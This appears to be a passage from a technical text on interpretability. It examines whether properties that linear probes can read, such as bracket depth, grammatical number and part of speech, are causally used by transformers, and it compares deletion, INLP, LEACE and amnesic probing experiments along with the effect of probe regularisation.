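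### Readable properties that a network does not need

Networks can encode properties that don't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks on only the 69,652 pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help these networks choose an answer. They trained others on equally large samples with mixed tenses, and probed both kinds for the tense of new sentences. They ran the same experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object.

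The table gives the probes' accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, mixed data | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, mixed data | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
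| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference to how well a probe could read it. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but the probes still did better than chance when the word vectors were initialised randomly. The words that indicated the answer in the probe's training data did not appear in its test data, so the probe could not have succeeded by memorising them.

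Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c", which was unrelated to the answer, at a random place in half of the strings. A probe still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. It was more accurate on networks with larger hidden states, although those networks were no better at the task. Spare capacity may therefore make it easier for a network to keep irrelevant information.

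None of these networks were transformers, but one counterexample is enough to show that a probe can be highly accurate even when the model doesn't use the property being probed. Similarly, in Dyck-1, an averaging attention head produces the ratio of depth to length, and the exact depth could be readable only as a by-product of that ratio.

### Deleting depth just before the output layer

To test whether a one-layer transformer trained on Shuffle-k uses depth, Singh deleted the depth signal from it. Singh started with the weight matrix W of a linear classifier for the depth of one bracket type. The singular value decomposition of W gives the direction w in which a step of fixed length changes the classifier's scores the most. If every row of W is a multiple of one direction u, as in a classifier that reads depth from a single scale, then w is u, but if each depth has its own direction, w captures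 only part of what the classifier reads.

Singh removed this direction from the final hidden states with

h′ = h − α(w·h)w,

where w has length 1 and α sets the strength of the deletion. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the state has no component left along w. The output layer then made its predictions from h′. Singh did not rerun any other part of the network.

At full strength, the share of Shuffle-6 strings with a correct set of legal symbols at every token fell to almost zero. The share of individual tokens with a correct set fell much less. Deleting random directions had no effect on either measure. Singh also reports experiments on Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-8, and concludes that the stack representation is causally necessary for the model's performance.

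Singh attributes the difference between the two measures to small errors adding up over a string. But the same pattern would appear if the network had lost only one yes-or-no fact, whether any round bracket is open. Suppose w·h is 0 when no round bracket is open and at least 6 when one is, and the output layer's score for `)` is w·h − 3. After the deletion, w·h is always 0, so the score is always −3 and the network never predicts `)`.

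In Shuffle-6 strings of 24 brackets, this network would still be right at the roughly 68 percent of tokens where no round bracket is open. It would get a whole string right only if the string contained no round brackets, which is true of 11 percent of strings with 24 brackets and 1 percent with 50. If the constant had the opposite sign, the network would always predict `)` and fail on every string, because no closing bracket is legal after the last token.

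In Shuffle-6, most of the probe's training labels are 0 or 1, so its strongest direction probably separates those two depths. The collapse is therefore evidence that the network uses information about whether each depth is zero. It does not show that the network uses the difference between depths 2 and 3, which its task never requires.

We already knew that the output layer reads whether each depth is zero from the final hidden state. Singh's new finding is that the depth probe's main direction overlaps with the direction the output layer reads. A researcher could also check this overlap by comparing w with the output layer's weights. The random deletions show that removing an arbitrary direction does not break the network, but they are a weak control. A random direction with 64 entries has an average squared cosine of only 1/64 with the output weights, so deleting it barely changes the scores.

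Singh also takes the sharp collapse as a sign that the hidden states hold no other encoding of depth that could partly compensate. However, the output layer's weights were fixed, so the layer could not have switched to another encoding even if one existed. In a transformer trained to output depth, Jiang found that a newly trained probe still read depth perfectly after such a deletion, although the network's accuracy had fallen by almost a third.

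### Deleting depth when the task is to name the bracket

Sharma and colleagues got the opposite result in transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained these on Dyck-(20,10) and on four harder languages with up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of 18. They measured long-distance accuracy, which is how often the network predicts the right type of closing bracket when the matching opening bracket is at least 10 tokens back.

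In the Dyck-(20,10) network, the depth probe's correlation with the true depth fell from 0.67 to 0.38 on deeper strings. It fell further, to 0.18, when the researchers fitted the probe on strings of at most 64 brackets and tested it on strings of at least 128, where the typical error was nearly five levels. The deeper and longer strings were unusual compared with the probe's fitting data but not with the network's training data, which included strings of up to 512 brackets. The network's long-distance accuracy stayed at 99.4 percent or higher on both sets.

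Deleting the depth direction from the final hidden states did not lower accuracy on the harder languages. Sharma and colleagues compare this result with the correlation of 0.67, which comes from the easier language. In the networks trained on the harder languages, the depth probe's R² was between 0.71 and 0.89, so a poor probe fit cannot explain why the deletion had no effect.

Blocking attention to the top of the stack lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link. At a closing bracket, the second layer normally puts about 98 percent or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. The researchers removed that link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, so the other tokens shared all the weight.

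| Language | Depth R² | Accuracy before blocking | Accuracy after blocking | Guessing among k types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 0.89 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 0.85 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 0.71 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 0.72 | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The last two columns are almost equal, so without the link the network could do no better than guess the type. A random link usually carries very little weight, so we would expect blocking it to do little harm. The comparison still shows that blocking a link does not in itself disrupt the network.

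Sharma and colleagues ran a second experiment to find when the type of an opening bracket reaches the token where the network predicts the closing bracket. They changed the opening bracket's type, which made the network predict the wrong closing bracket, and then replaced the hidden state at the prediction token with the one from the original string. Replacing it before the second layer's attention never restored the right answer, and replacing it afterwards always did. As they note, the perfect score afterwards is guaranteed, because the rest of the calculation depends only on that hidden state. The failure beforehand is more informative, because it means that the token did not yet have the type it needed. But the experiment cannot show whether the network uses depth, because changing a bracket's type leaves every depth the same.

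#### A deletion that should have done damage

One of their supplementary results suggests that the deletion test can miss a property the network certainly uses. A linear probe read the type of the top bracket from the final hidden states with 100 percent accuracy. The output layer must use this information to predict the closing bracket, because those states are its only input. Yet deleting the direction the probe found did far less damage than blocking the attention link.

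Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. However, attention writes its result into the residual stream, and the output layer reads it from there. It seems more likely that the network spreads information about 20 or more bracket types over many directions, so deleting a little of it leaves the rest usable. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a model does not need a property if it stays as accurate after researchers suppress that property. This inference holds only if the suppression is thorough, and it does not seem to have been thorough for the bracket type.

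The researchers also deleted directions that encode the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. Removing 8 such directions from the Dyck-(20,10) network lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, while removing 8 random directions lowered it by 48.5. The random directions probably did more harm because they overlapped with the information about bracket types, which the distance directions largely avoided. Singh found the reverse, that deleting the probe's direction was harmful and deleting random ones was not. But Singh deleted only one direction at a time, and the output layer in Shuffle-k needs only one yes-or-no answer per bracket type.

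### Why the two results do not conflict

The two studies scored predictions that depend on different facts about the string.

| | Singh | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Shuffle-k | Dyck-(k,m) |
| Scored prediction | all legal next symbols | type of the closing bracket |
| What the prediction depends on | whether each depth is zero | type of the top bracket |
| Layers | 1 | 2 |
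| Accuracy after deleting the depth direction | almost no whole strings right | unchanged |

In Shuffle-k, the output layer must make mistakes if it loses the information about whether each depth is zero. In Dyck-(k,m), the output layer can predict the closing bracket without using the depth once attention has copied the top bracket's type to the current token.

Depth may still be useful in the final states of Sharma and colleagues' networks. Their program for generating strings always closes a bracket when it reaches the maximum depth, and it can end a string only at depth zero. A network that predicts the next token well therefore has to recognise both situations. Deleting depth might make the network give some probability to opening brackets at the maximum depth, or to the end marker when brackets are still open. Long-distance accuracy would not reflect either mistake, because it measures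 only whether the network predicts the right type of closing bracket.

Two more experiments would test this explanation. In the Dyck networks, researchers could delete the depth direction again and measure the probabilities the model assigns to opening brackets and the end marker. In the Shuffle networks, they could train a depth probe only on tokens where the depth is at least 1, then delete the direction it finds. If the output layer uses only whether each depth is zero, the first deletion should make predictions worse and the second should have little effect, provided that the second direction does not also separate depth 0 from the rest.

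### What a cut after attention can miss

Both studies deleted depth from the final hidden states, after the last attention step. Singh's network has only one layer, so its attention reads the symbol and position vectors before any depth has been computed, and could not have used depth. Sharma and colleagues' networks have a second attention step, which could use depth computed in the first layer. Deleting depth after that step does not change its attention weights, so the deletion cannot rule out that attention used depth.

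In the hand-built network of Yao and colleagues, for example, the first layer computes the depth of every token, and the second layer attends to the latest opening bracket at the current depth. For the third token of `[()]`, the second layer has the following attention scores with and without the depth information from the first layer.

| Token | Score with depth | Score without depth |
|---|---|---|
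| `[` | 82.25 | 2.25 |
| `(` | 74.05 | 2.50 |
| `)` | 80.75 | 0.75 |

With depth available, the head selects `[` and the network correctly predicts `]`. If we delete depth between the two layers, the head selects `(` because it is the most recent opening bracket, and the network wrongly predicts `)`. If we delete depth only after the second layer, the network still predicts the correct type. A researcher who tried only the later deletion would wrongly conclude that this network does not use depth to choose the bracket type.

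Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that their trained networks do something similar. They worked out how the directions their probes found appear in the second layer's queries and keys, deleted those components, and recalculated the attention weights. The share of attention on the top of the stack fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 when they deleted 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Deleting the components from only the queries or only the keys also reduced it sharply. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the structure that the probes read, which qualifies their broader claim that only the top of the stack is causally used.

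This evidence is weaker than the size of the drops suggests. The researchers report no comparison with random deletions from the queries and keys. Since removing 8 random directions from the final hidden states lowered accuracy by 48.5 points, removing 8 random dimensions here might also lower it considerably. The depth probe also has only one weight vector, so a subspace of 8 or more dimensions must include other information, probably from the distance probe. The result supports the view that the directions the probes read help steer attention, but it does not separate the effect of depth from that of distance. A more direct test would delete only the depth direction after the first layer, let the second layer run, and compare the drop in accuracy with that from deleting random directions.

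#### Grammatical number in BERT

The timing of a cut also matters in a larger model. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, studied how BERT chooses between forms such as "goes" and "go". In "The boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies", the model has to get the number from "boy" and use it at the blank. They removed number from one of these positions at a time, repeating the deletion until a linear probe could no longer read it.

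Removing the noun's grammatical number from the noun's position hurt performance only up to layer 8 of 12, and removing it from the verb's position hurt only after layer 9. A linear probe could still read the number from the noun almost perfectly in the last layers. Removing it from the noun only in those layers would have no effect, although the model had relied on it there in earlier layers.

Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to the noun over ranges of layers. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when they blocked only the verb position's attention to the noun, and by up to about 40 when they blocked every token's. Much of the information about the noun therefore reached the verb position through other tokens, so testing only the direct link would have underestimated how much the model depended on the noun.

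Nouns and verbs also stored number in different directions. Deleting the verb directions from a noun's hidden state did no harm, nor did deleting the noun directions from a verb's. Depth could likewise be stored in different directions in a bracket network, where the current token's depth contributes to the query and an earlier bracket's depth to the key. A probe trained on closing brackets might then find a different direction from one trained on opening brackets.

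Two networks trained on the same task can also have the important link in different layers. Sharma and colleagues trained four small transformers on an agreement task of this kind, and each reached at least 99.2 percent accuracy. Blocking the second layer's link from the verb to the subject reduced three of them to chance. The fourth also used its first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked the link in both layers. One of their bracket networks also relied on attention in its first layer.

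### Readability and causal effect during training

A property might become readable early in training and only later start to affect the model's answers. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) looked for such a delay in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested eight saved versions of each model, from training step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four families of tasks with known answers. Xun fixed the measurements and decision rules before collecting the data.

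A linear probe could already read the target variable almost perfectly at step 1,000 in every model. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.990. It took much more training before the models' own output scores separated right answers from wrong ones. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524, barely better than chance, to 0.909 at the end of training.

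To measure causal effect, Xun added the probe's direction to the hidden states and measured how much the right answer's score changed relative to the best alternative. Xun compared this change with the effect of adding random directions of the same length at the same place. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the probe's direction had no more effect than random ones by Xun's criterion, a z-score between −2 and 2. In four cases, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely. The only significant improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000.

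If these z-scores follow a normal distribution, about two of 48 would fall outside that range by chance, so the single improvement means little. The four harmful cases are harder to dismiss because they all occurred early. Xun had also set out to test whether the start of causal influence shifts with model size or training time, and both tests were indeterminate.

The paper's subtitle says that representations "become readable before they become causal", but its data hardly show them becoming causal. None of the models had a significant effect at the final checkpoint, so we cannot say how long the delay is or whether it ends. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was also greater than the largest effect Xun found anywhere, so the experiment could have missed small effects there. The earliest checkpoint came after 1,000 training steps. Without an untrained model for comparison,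 we cannot tell whether training made the variable readable or whether a probe could have read it from the prompt's words from the start.

Adding a direction also tests something different from deleting one. A small push may not change the answer even if the model relies on the property. In the circuit that closes Python lists, for example, raising the second head's score from 5 below the threshold to 4 below it increases the attention weight only from 0.7 to 1.8 percent, although the same signal decides the output when it crosses the threshold. In the cases where Xun found no effect, there was none at any of the several strengths tried. This makes it less likely that the push was too small, but does not show what would happen if the property were absent.

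Sharma and colleagues' bracket network showed no obvious delay. By training step 5,000, a probe could read depth, attention had settled on the top of the stack, and accuracy was near its maximum. Yet deleting depth from the final states had almost no effect on the choice of bracket.

Fully trained language models can also differ in how much a property that a probe can read affects their predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear map could recover a concept's parent in a hierarchy, and whether the corresponding directions could change the model's word predictions. The maps recovered the parent reasonably accurately in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions often had only a weak effect on the predictions.

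The model may use only part of a probe's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from Gemma-2-9B's hidden states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, to find the features most closely aligned with the probe and those that the model used. The two sets overlapped by only about 12 percent. Deleting features in both sets changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for features in only the probe's set and 1 percent for random ones.

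## Why deleting one direction does not settle the matter

After deleting a probe's direction, researchers usually treat a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and a negligible drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property from the hidden state. Jiang tested this assumption on stack depth and found it false.

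Deleting the direction a probe reads can leave the property in the network. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second entry. The effect on the model depends on which copy the rest of the network reads.

| Copy the network reads | Network's accuracy after deletion | New probe's accuracy |
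|---|---|---|
| First | collapses | unchanged |
| Second | unchanged | unchanged |

The network uses y in both cases, and in both cases y is still in the hidden state after the deletion.

Deleting the single direction (1, 1) instead would have removed both copies, because both lie along it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves in general that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every class. In the example, the averages for "no" and "yes" are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Deleting the first entry leaves (0, 0) and (0, 1), which a new probe can still separate.

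A probe's weights don't necessarily point along the difference between the averages, because they also depend on how noisy each entry is and how the entries correlate. Also, the averages for eleven depths can differ along as many as ten directions. If a network gives each depth its own entry, for example, deleting one direction leaves most of the differences in place.

### Refitting the probe

To check whether a deletion worked, we can train a new probe on the altered hidden states. Jiang did this for the first layer of the four-layer transformer that had learned to output depth. Probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion, yet the deletion reduced the network's accuracy by close to a third (an appendix puts the drop at 64 percent).

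Jiang repeated the check for five architectures on three tasks, with four training runs each. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's score was within 0.02 of the old one. Deleting every direction the classifier used (ten for depth) did not prevent recovery either.

Jiang concludes that neither a large drop in accuracy nor a negligible one shows whether a model needs the property. But after a large drop, like the one Singh found on Shuffle-6, we can infer that the network must use something along the probe's direction, either depth or something correlated with it, even if the hidden state holds another copy. Jiang also deleted random directions with about the same variance as the probe's, and this never reduced the accuracy above chance by more than 0.4 percent.

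A negligible drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than a large one, because the network may be using another copy of the depth information. Sharma and colleagues deleted the depth direction and accuracy stayed the same. This would be good evidence that the output layer does not use depth only if a new probe could not find depth after the deletion.

### Deleting directions until a new probe fails

If deleting one direction is not enough, we can delete more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

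1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses from every hidden state.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and delete its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The nullspace of a classifier with weight matrix W is the set of vectors h for which Wh = 0. Step 2 replaces each hidden state with the nearest vector in that set, so the classifier gives every state the same scores. For h = (y, y), the first round might delete the first entry and the second round the second entry. A third classifier would then do no better than chance. Each new classifier's directions are at right angles to those of the earlier classifiers, so all the deletions combine into a single projection.

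Ravfogel and colleagues developed INLP to remove information about gender from word vectors. Before INLP was applied, a linear classifier separated words with male and female associations perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent, because INLP removes only the information that a linear classifier can use.

Deleting what a linear probe can use could still leave information about brackets. Suppose one entry of the hidden state, x, is 0 when no bracket is open, 1 when the top bracket is round and −1 when it is square. If both types are equally common, the average of x is 0 whether or not a bracket is open. No linear probe can use x to tell whether the depth is zero, so a linear method need not delete it. But a feed-forward block can compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is 1 exactly when a bracket is open. Belrose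 and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear function from recovering a property, without destroying other information, is intractable unless we know in detail how the data arose.

#### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what BERT needs to predict words. They erased a property from its hidden states, let the model continue from the altered states, and measured how well it still predicted words. The table shows results for five properties erased from the last layer's hidden states, which have 768 entries. The words were visible in the input, so the unaltered model got 94 percent right.

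| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

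Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell whether a word started a phrase, but erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across six properties, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

The last column shows why the experiment needs random subspaces of equal size for comparison. Erasing grammatical relations seems to destroy the model's performance, but so does deleting 738 random directions, because only about 30 of the 768 remain. Without that comparison, we would attribute the whole drop to grammar.

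In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. If accuracy had dropped only because the property was missing, it should have recovered. It rose to 97.3 percent for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

#### Erasing with fewer directions

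Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In two of them, removing random directions did more damage than INLP. For the 45 parts of speech, word accuracy was 14.6 percent after INLP and 4.9 percent after random removal, which reverses the original result.

They then tried two methods that work directly on the class averages. LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues, makes all the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Mean projection deletes the difference between each class's average and the average of the other classes. For the 45 parts of speech, each method removed 45 directions, while INLP removed 765.

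| Method | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Either of the newer methods lets us conclude that BERT's predictions depend on part-of-speech information, but the dependence is much weaker than the INLP figure alone would suggest.

The erasure method can change which layer seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 directions and LEACE only 17.

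Erasing a property from one layer doesn't necessarily keep it out of later ones. After Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A transformer trained on brackets could similarly recompute depth by attending to the earlier brackets again. Belrose and colleagues address this by erasing the property at every layer in turn. In Pythia-160M, this raised the prediction loss from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte of text, while random erasure raised it to 0.99.

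### Erasing depth from small networks

Jiang used INLP to erase depth from the first layer where it became readable in each four-layer network. The hidden states had 128 entries, and Jiang deleted up to 100 directions, one at a time. The table gives the drop in the network's accuracy as a share of its original accuracy above chance, so 0 means no drop and 1 means accuracy fell to chance. The last column is the accuracy of a new probe after all 100 deletions.

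| Network | 32 depth directions | 32 random directions | 100 depth directions | 100 random directions | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 31% |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 45% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 40% |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 42% |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 38% |

If the transformer was almost always right before, the drop of 0.83 after removing 32 directions that carry depth leaves it right about 25 percent of the time. Someone who knew only each token's position could do about as well. Removing 32 random directions would leave the transformer right about 97 percent of the time, so it depends heavily on the directions that carry depth.

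Deleting 32 directions still does not test whether the network can work without depth information, because some of that information remains. Even after 100 deletions, a new probe is right 31 percent of the time. But deleting 100 of the 128 directions at random already worsens the network's performance by 0.59, so we can no longer tell how much of the damage comes from losing depth information.

Jiang's stopping rule may have made the problem worse. To bring a probe down to Jiang's chance level of 9 percent, INLP would have to delete information about position as well as depth, so some of the 100 directions probably encoded position. LEACE would be a better choice because it needs at most ten directions to equalise the averages of eleven depths. Deleting ten random directions should do little harm, given that deleting 32 made a difference of only 0.04.

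The same method worked much better on parity. In Mamba-2, INLP needed 66 directions on average to bring the probe down to 52 percent, where guessing scores 50. The network lost 0.97 of its accuracy above chance, while random removal had no measurable effect. Deleting a single direction had cost at most 5 percent in these experiments, so someone relying on that test would have concluded that parity hardly mattered. (An appendix gives larger drops for single deletions on parity, up to 32 percent in the transformer, so their exact size is uncertain.)

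In one Mamba network, INLP erased parity with 23 deletions. A new probe then scored 51 percent, but the network still solved the task. This was the only network in which the erasure was complete and did no damage. The network evidently did not need a linearly readable form of parity at that layer, though it could have used a nonlinear one.

The four Mamba networks trained on parity lost 0.46 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The transformers trained on depth had a smaller standard deviation, 0.11 for the 32-direction result. With only four runs per architecture, small differences between architectures mean little.

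Jiang also fine-tuned larger models to output depth. Deleting 256 of 768 directions lowered Pythia-160M's score by 0.92, compared with 0.42 for random directions. In Mamba-130M, the drops were 0.71 and 0.10. The Mamba result shows that the deleted directions matter more than random ones, but neither model had fully lost the information, since new probes still recovered depth with 42 percent accuracy in Pythia and 49 percent in Mamba.

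### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Jiang tested whether a deletion does the most damage at the layer where the probe predicts depth most accurately, by deleting the probe's direction at each layer of three fine-tuned models. The drops are again given as shares of the accuracy above chance.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Drop at that layer | Layer with the largest drop | Largest drop |
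|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 12 | 19% | 8 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 23 | 4% | 10 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 24 | 0.7% | 20 | 46% |

In all three models, deleting the direction caused the largest drop at an earlier layer than the one with the best probe score. The contrast was sharpest in Mamba, where the probe was 99 percent accurate at the last layer but deleting the direction there had almost no effect. A researcher who tested only that layer would have concluded that Mamba did not use depth.

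However, the distance between the two layers is less certain than it appears in the table, because the probe's best layer is often only slightly better than others. Jiang's usual rule of taking the earliest near-best layer selects a layer from 7 to 11 for Pythia-160M, depending on the training run, and that range includes layer 8, where the drop was largest. The drops also varied widely, with standard deviations of 19 to 23 percentage points across four runs. On parity, the two layers were the same in Pythia-160M, though the drop there was under 4 percent.

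These experiments each delete one direction, so they measure how fragile each layer is, not whether the model needs depth there. In another experiment, Jiang replaced one token's hidden state at Mamba's second-to-last layer with the state from a string that had a different depth at that point. This restored 98 percent of the difference in the score for the other string's depth. The hidden state therefore contained almost everything the model needed to output the depth, even though deleting one direction near the end of the model had little effect.

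### How fitting decides which direction a probe finds

Many directions can predict the same property, and the way we fit the probe affects which one we get. Emneby, Yocum and Allen show in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) that fitting a regression probe without a penalty tends to produce directions along which the hidden states hardly vary.

To see why, we can describe each hidden state by its coordinates along the principal directions that PCA finds. These coordinates are uncorrelated, so the probe's best weight for one direction doesn't depend on its weights for the others. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of the j-th hidden state along one direction and fⱼ the value to predict, both with their averages subtracted. The best weight w minimises

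Σ(w·zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σzⱼ(w·zⱼ − fⱼ) + λw = 0, and therefore

w = Σzⱼfⱼ / (Σzⱼ² + λ) = covariance / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, λ is zero and the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. A direction with very little variance can then get a huge weight even if its covariance with the property is tiny. The following numbers are made up to show the effect.

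| Direction | Variance | Covariance with depth | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ/n = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Quiet | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.10 |

The loud direction explains 100 times as much of the variation in depth as the quiet one, but the unpenalised probe gives the quiet one 20 times as much weight. Deleting this probe's direction would leave more than 99 percent of the loud coordinate intact, so it would barely affect a network that reads depth from that coordinate. Deleting the penalised probe's direction would remove about 96 percent of the loud coordinate.

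The covariance can even be accidental. In a sample of n examples, a direction unrelated to the property typically has a covariance of about σ_v·σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the property. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a weight of about

σ_f / (σ_v·√n),

which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks. With 10,000 examples, a σ_f of 1 and a σ_v of 0.001, the weight would be about 10 by chance alone. With a fixed penalty, the weight goes to zero instead.

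Standardising the entries can cancel this protection. If the entries are uncorrelated, each standardised entry has a variance of 1, so the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor. Converting the weights back to the original scale then gives the same direction as an unpenalised probe. This argument applies only roughly to Jiang's probes, because real entries are correlated and the probes are classifiers. Jiang did find such a case, however, in Mamba-130M fine-tuned on parity. The probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and deleting it lowered the model's performance by 0.02 percent, while deleting up to 256 directions with INLP lowered it by 89 percent.

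Sharma and colleagues did not standardise, but their penalty of λ = 1 may have been too weak to matter. With 10,000 tokens, for example, λ/n would be only 0.0001. Measuring the variance along their depth direction would show whether the deletion had removed anything substantial.

#### Results in two transformers

Emneby and colleagues tested their account on a four-layer toy transformer and on Llama-2-7B. The toy network predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to estimate the probability of each state. These probabilities determine the correct prediction for the next symbol, so researchers who change the estimate inside the network know exactly how the output should change.

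In Llama, they probed for the birth years of 8,000 people, using prompts that ended with "was born in 19". They then replaced one person's hidden-state component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the right effect on the output rather than to predict the property.

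| Network | How they found the direction | Probe's error | Output error after the change | Variance along the direction | Angle to the direction trained for effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Probe, no penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| Toy | Probe, with penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| Toy | Trained for effect | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama | Probe, no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
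| Llama | Probe, with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Llama | Trained for effect | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the unpenalised probe predicted the property best on the data used to fit it, but its direction had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, its mean squared error on the output was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The penalised probes predicted less accurately, but their directions changed the output almost as well as directions trained to change it.

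Testing on new data does not always expose the problem. It did in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people while the penalised probe's error barely changed. In the toy network, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times as accurate as the penalised one on held-out sequences, yet deleting its direction had almost no effect. More than 90 percent of the probe's squared weight lay along one direction, in which the activations had a standard deviation of about a billionth.

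The penalty does not simply favour directions with high variance. In Llama, the penalised probe's direction had a variance of 3.8 and barely overlapped with a principal direction with a variance of 25,570, which had little to do with birth years. As the penalty strength λ increased, the output error first fell and then rose, while the probe's own error rose throughout. The penalty that gives the most accurate probe therefore does not give the most effective direction.

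Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the output. They chose it and measured its effect on the same data, so the reported effects may be slightly too high, although choosing among only about a dozen probes should limit this bias. Their derivation covers regression probes, whereas most depth probes are classifiers. Llama was the only language model they tested, and even its best direction only halved the output error.

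Choosing the penalty this way also requires knowing what the model should output after the change. We often know this for bracket networks. If we change the depth from 1 to 0 in a network trained on Dyck-1, it should stop predicting `)`. But changing the depth from 3 to 2 should not change the output, so this method could find a direction for whether any bracket is open, though not one for the exact depth.
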